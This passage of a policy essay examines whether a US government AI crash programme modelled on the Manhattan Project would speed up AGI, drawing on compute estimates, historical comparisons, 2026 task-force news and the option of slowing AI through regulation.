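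The proposal is less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels that oblige American suppliers to fill an order before their other work. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* reports that the Commission gave no specific funding plans. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, suggested simplifying the rules for data centres, which would cost the government very little.

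Berg and Ho used two methods to estimate the largest training run that a project of this kind could carry out. They assumed that the US government would start the project, pool the private sector's compute and spend up to NASA's peak share of GDP, with enough political support to continue.

The first assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with four-fifths of it going on hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price, and Berg and Ho expect this to improve by 30 percent a year. Assuming 40 percent utilisation and a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic, they calculate that the chips could perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

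The second method adds up the hardware that American companies were already likely to buy, at an average of about $230 billion a year. Pooled, this hardware would equal 27 million H100s and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho settle on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run when they wrote.

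The second method needs no public money for chips, because it counts chips that companies would have bought anyway. It would take those chips from many owners and use them all to train one model for 100 days, leaving none of them free for experiments or customers. By comparison, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

Berg and Ho acknowledge other reasons the estimate may be too high. A government might start such a project only during a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips. Developers also need time for trial runs at intermediate sizes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff than expected, though it was a much smaller step than 500-fold. The estimate also leaves out how much the project's own orders would push up prices.

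### How much sooner the run would come

The project's lead depends on how quickly private training runs would have grown without it. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. From there, private developers would need a 500-fold increase to match the project:

| Yearly growth of the largest private run | Private run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ operations | Project's lead |
|---|---|---|
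| 3× | Autumn 2030 | 2.8 years |
| 4× | Summer 2029 | 1.6 years |
| 5× | End of 2028 | 1 year |

Berg and Ho's own figure is about two years. They compare against Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which examined whether fourfold yearly growth could last until the end of the decade. That depended on whether developers would invest hundreds of billions of dollars, which they have since done.

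Berg and Ho attribute about half of the lead to putting the country's AI compute under one organisation, which would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have, or roughly one year of growth. They attribute the rest to building power plants faster and using more of the chips for a single training run. No government started such a project in 2025, so the end of 2027 is no longer a realistic date, but a government that pooled compute later could still gain about a year.

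Pooling chips to gain a year's lead in compute gives less than a year's lead in AI, because it doesn't bring better algorithms forward. When compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve by 3 to 10 times, a fivefold larger run equals about five to seven months of their combined progress. Pooling could have a larger effect on the speed of a later intelligence explosion. At λ = 0.5, a project with four to five times the compute would go through a software-driven explosion about twice as fast, though other developers would have less compute.

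### Whether AGI is enough like a bomb

The Manhattan Project spent its money after physicists had settled much of the basic science. German chemists discovered fission in 1938, and physicists soon realised that it might allow a chain reaction. President Roosevelt gave final approval for the bomb in December 1942, the month Fermi's reactor first worked. Most of the money went on producing fuel, which engineers could speed up by building larger factories. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence that would let them calculate how large a computer AGI needs.

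Stine emphasises that the bomb and the Moon landing both gave engineers a concrete goal. When the US government funded energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, it wanted secure supplies, low prices and a clean environment all at once. It spent $118 billion over 35 years (in 2008 prices), about as much as on the bomb and the Moon landing together, but most observers consider the results poorer.

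AGI falls somewhere between these cases. The Commission defined it as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A project could reach the first goal while still being far from the second. AI has one advantage over the energy programme, which had to develop products that could compete with cheap oil. Customers already pay for AI, so a developer can find out along the way whether its systems are useful.

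The lack of a theory also need not prevent progress. Developers made language models far more general without one, by training larger models and measuring what they could do. A crash programme could speed up this kind of progress. It would be a poor way to solve a problem such as lasting memory if the solution is an idea that nobody has had, because a model 500 times the size of Grok 3 might still start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

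A government could reduce the risk of choosing the wrong methods by backing many ideas at once, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium and plutonium. A project that pooled every chip for one enormous training run would lose that protection, and could end up spending most of its money on the wrong methods, as DARPA did in the 1980s.

### Powers that only a state has

Little of a crash programme's advantage comes from money, as the example of electric power shows. Berg and Ho calculate that their 27 million chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. They put the cost of enough gas-fired plants at about $8 billion, or 3 percent of one year's budget. Private developers could afford that too, but only the government can use the Defense Production Act to make a turbine manufacturer fill its orders first. It used the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic,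 and the Manhattan Project had a similar power.

The government might also requisition electricity from existing plants. Berg and Ho estimate that making up the shortfall at a large data centre under construction in Abilene, Texas, would take about 2 percent of the state's generating capacity. At another site, in Homer City, Pennsylvania, it would take about 6 percent. Other customers would have less power until somebody built new plants.

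Priority orders have less effect on chips. They can move an AI developer ahead of a car maker in the queue, but they can't produce chips for which no factory exists. They also don't bind foreign companies' factories abroad. TSMC does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan, and two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are South Korean.

Permits are different because they can increase the total supply. A grid connection approved in one year instead of five gives a developer four more years of use from the same investment. Extra money can't shorten the delay if it comes from a regulator or a local council.

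Pooling can also reduce duplicated research. In the earlier example, ten teams chose among ten ideas at random and tested only 6.5 of them on average. A single organisation could give each team a different idea and test all ten on the same budget, a gain of over 50 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice because companies already learn much about each other's work. A single organisation might also drop an unfashionable idea that one of ten rivals would have tried.

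Finally, a state can slow other countries' AI development. American export controls restrict the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, and the Commission wanted more staff to enforce them. Such controls cost little compared with a data centre. They can increase one country's lead, but they slow worldwide progress.

### Whether Washington will take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the American state to step in whatever the cost. In *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that around 2026 or 2027 people in Washington will become frightened, perhaps by the discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies, and ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. He expects the national security agencies to then become heavily involved "in one form or another".

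His argument is mainly about secrecy and control, since he expects AI to determine which country is militarily dominant. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues from security, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If that is right, the companies need guards, vetting and secure buildings more than they need capital. Those measures might slow research by making it harder for colleagues to share results.

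*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on LessWrong, replies that governments rarely take over technologies that matter in war. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but private companies make most of these and the state is just a customer, often not the largest. The internet, another of the post's examples, supports the argument less well because DARPA funded its early development.

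A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that AI resembles nuclear weapons more than electricity. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is so hard to produce that a government can control the whole technology by controlling that step. Huge training clusters might give governments similar control over AI. The comparison is reasonable for the first system at a given level of capability. But better algorithms and chips might cut the cost of repeating a training run about fourfold a year, far faster than uranium enrichment has ever become cheaper, and the comparison would then quickly weaken.

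By late 2026, part of Aschenbrenner's prediction had come true. Washington was alarmed, and on 4 October President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump had promised a body modelled on the Space Force, a military branch with a budget of tens of billions of dollars.

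The task force Trump announced is a committee that will coordinate the government's efforts and its dealings with companies, consumers and religious groups. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is the start of February 2027. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the task force will not operate as a research laboratory. Neither Trump's announcement nor these news reports mention a budget. The members could draw on their own agencies' money, but nobody has announced new money for AI development.

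The Justice Department formed a related task force in a memorandum of 13 October. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions over the misuse of AI. It has no role in funding research or data centres.

Federal AI funding comes through the ordinary budget and is still far from the scale of a crash programme. Federal AI research, plus a quarter of the military's $46 billion request for infrastructure, comes to about $16 billion a year. That is 0.05 percent of GDP, an eighth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, and Congress hasn't approved most of it. Aschenbrenner's timeline leaves another year for the government to commit more. So far, the government has responded to its fears with coordination, law enforcement and voluntary promises from companies.

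China may come closer to a crash programme relative to the size of its economy. If approved in full, the data-centre network its government was considering would cost about 400 billion yuan a year. That is just under 0.3 percent of China's GDP, about three quarters of the share the United States spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. But American export controls would make it harder for China than for the United States to turn the money into advanced chips.

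### Withholding public money as a brake

Cutting public funding in the United States would have only a small direct effect on the pace of AI, although people who want AI to slow down, such as Tomasik, might hope to achieve this through such cuts. If the $4.2 billion of federal research money disappeared from an illustrative world total of $100 billion, research would slow by 1.3 to 3 percent for λ between 0.3 and 0.7, a delay of about five to eleven days for each year the cut lasted.

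The delay could grow over a decade, as universities trained fewer researchers. The cut would do the most harm to work that companies neglect, such as independent tests, and some of that work helps outsiders judge whether AI is safe.

Ending tax relief would affect companies directly, but the relief lowers the price of their equipment by only about 2 percent, so few would cancel a project they expected to be profitable. Refusing to start a crash programme would prevent more acceleration than cutting the existing budget would, but the government has not committed money for one.

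A government that wanted to slow AI could do so much more effectively by using its legal powers. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 stopped work that the company could easily afford to continue. A regulator could impose such a pause on every developer in the country, or refuse permits for new data centres. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how far AI capabilities may advance in a given period, and prepare ways to halt particular research workloads in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favoured.

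These restrictions would also need public money. Inspectors would have to measure what companies are doing, and rival countries would want a way to verify each other's compliance before agreeing to slow down. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments fund work on both measurement and verification. So someone who wants slower AI progress has reason to oppose a national training project and still ask for a larger public AI budget.
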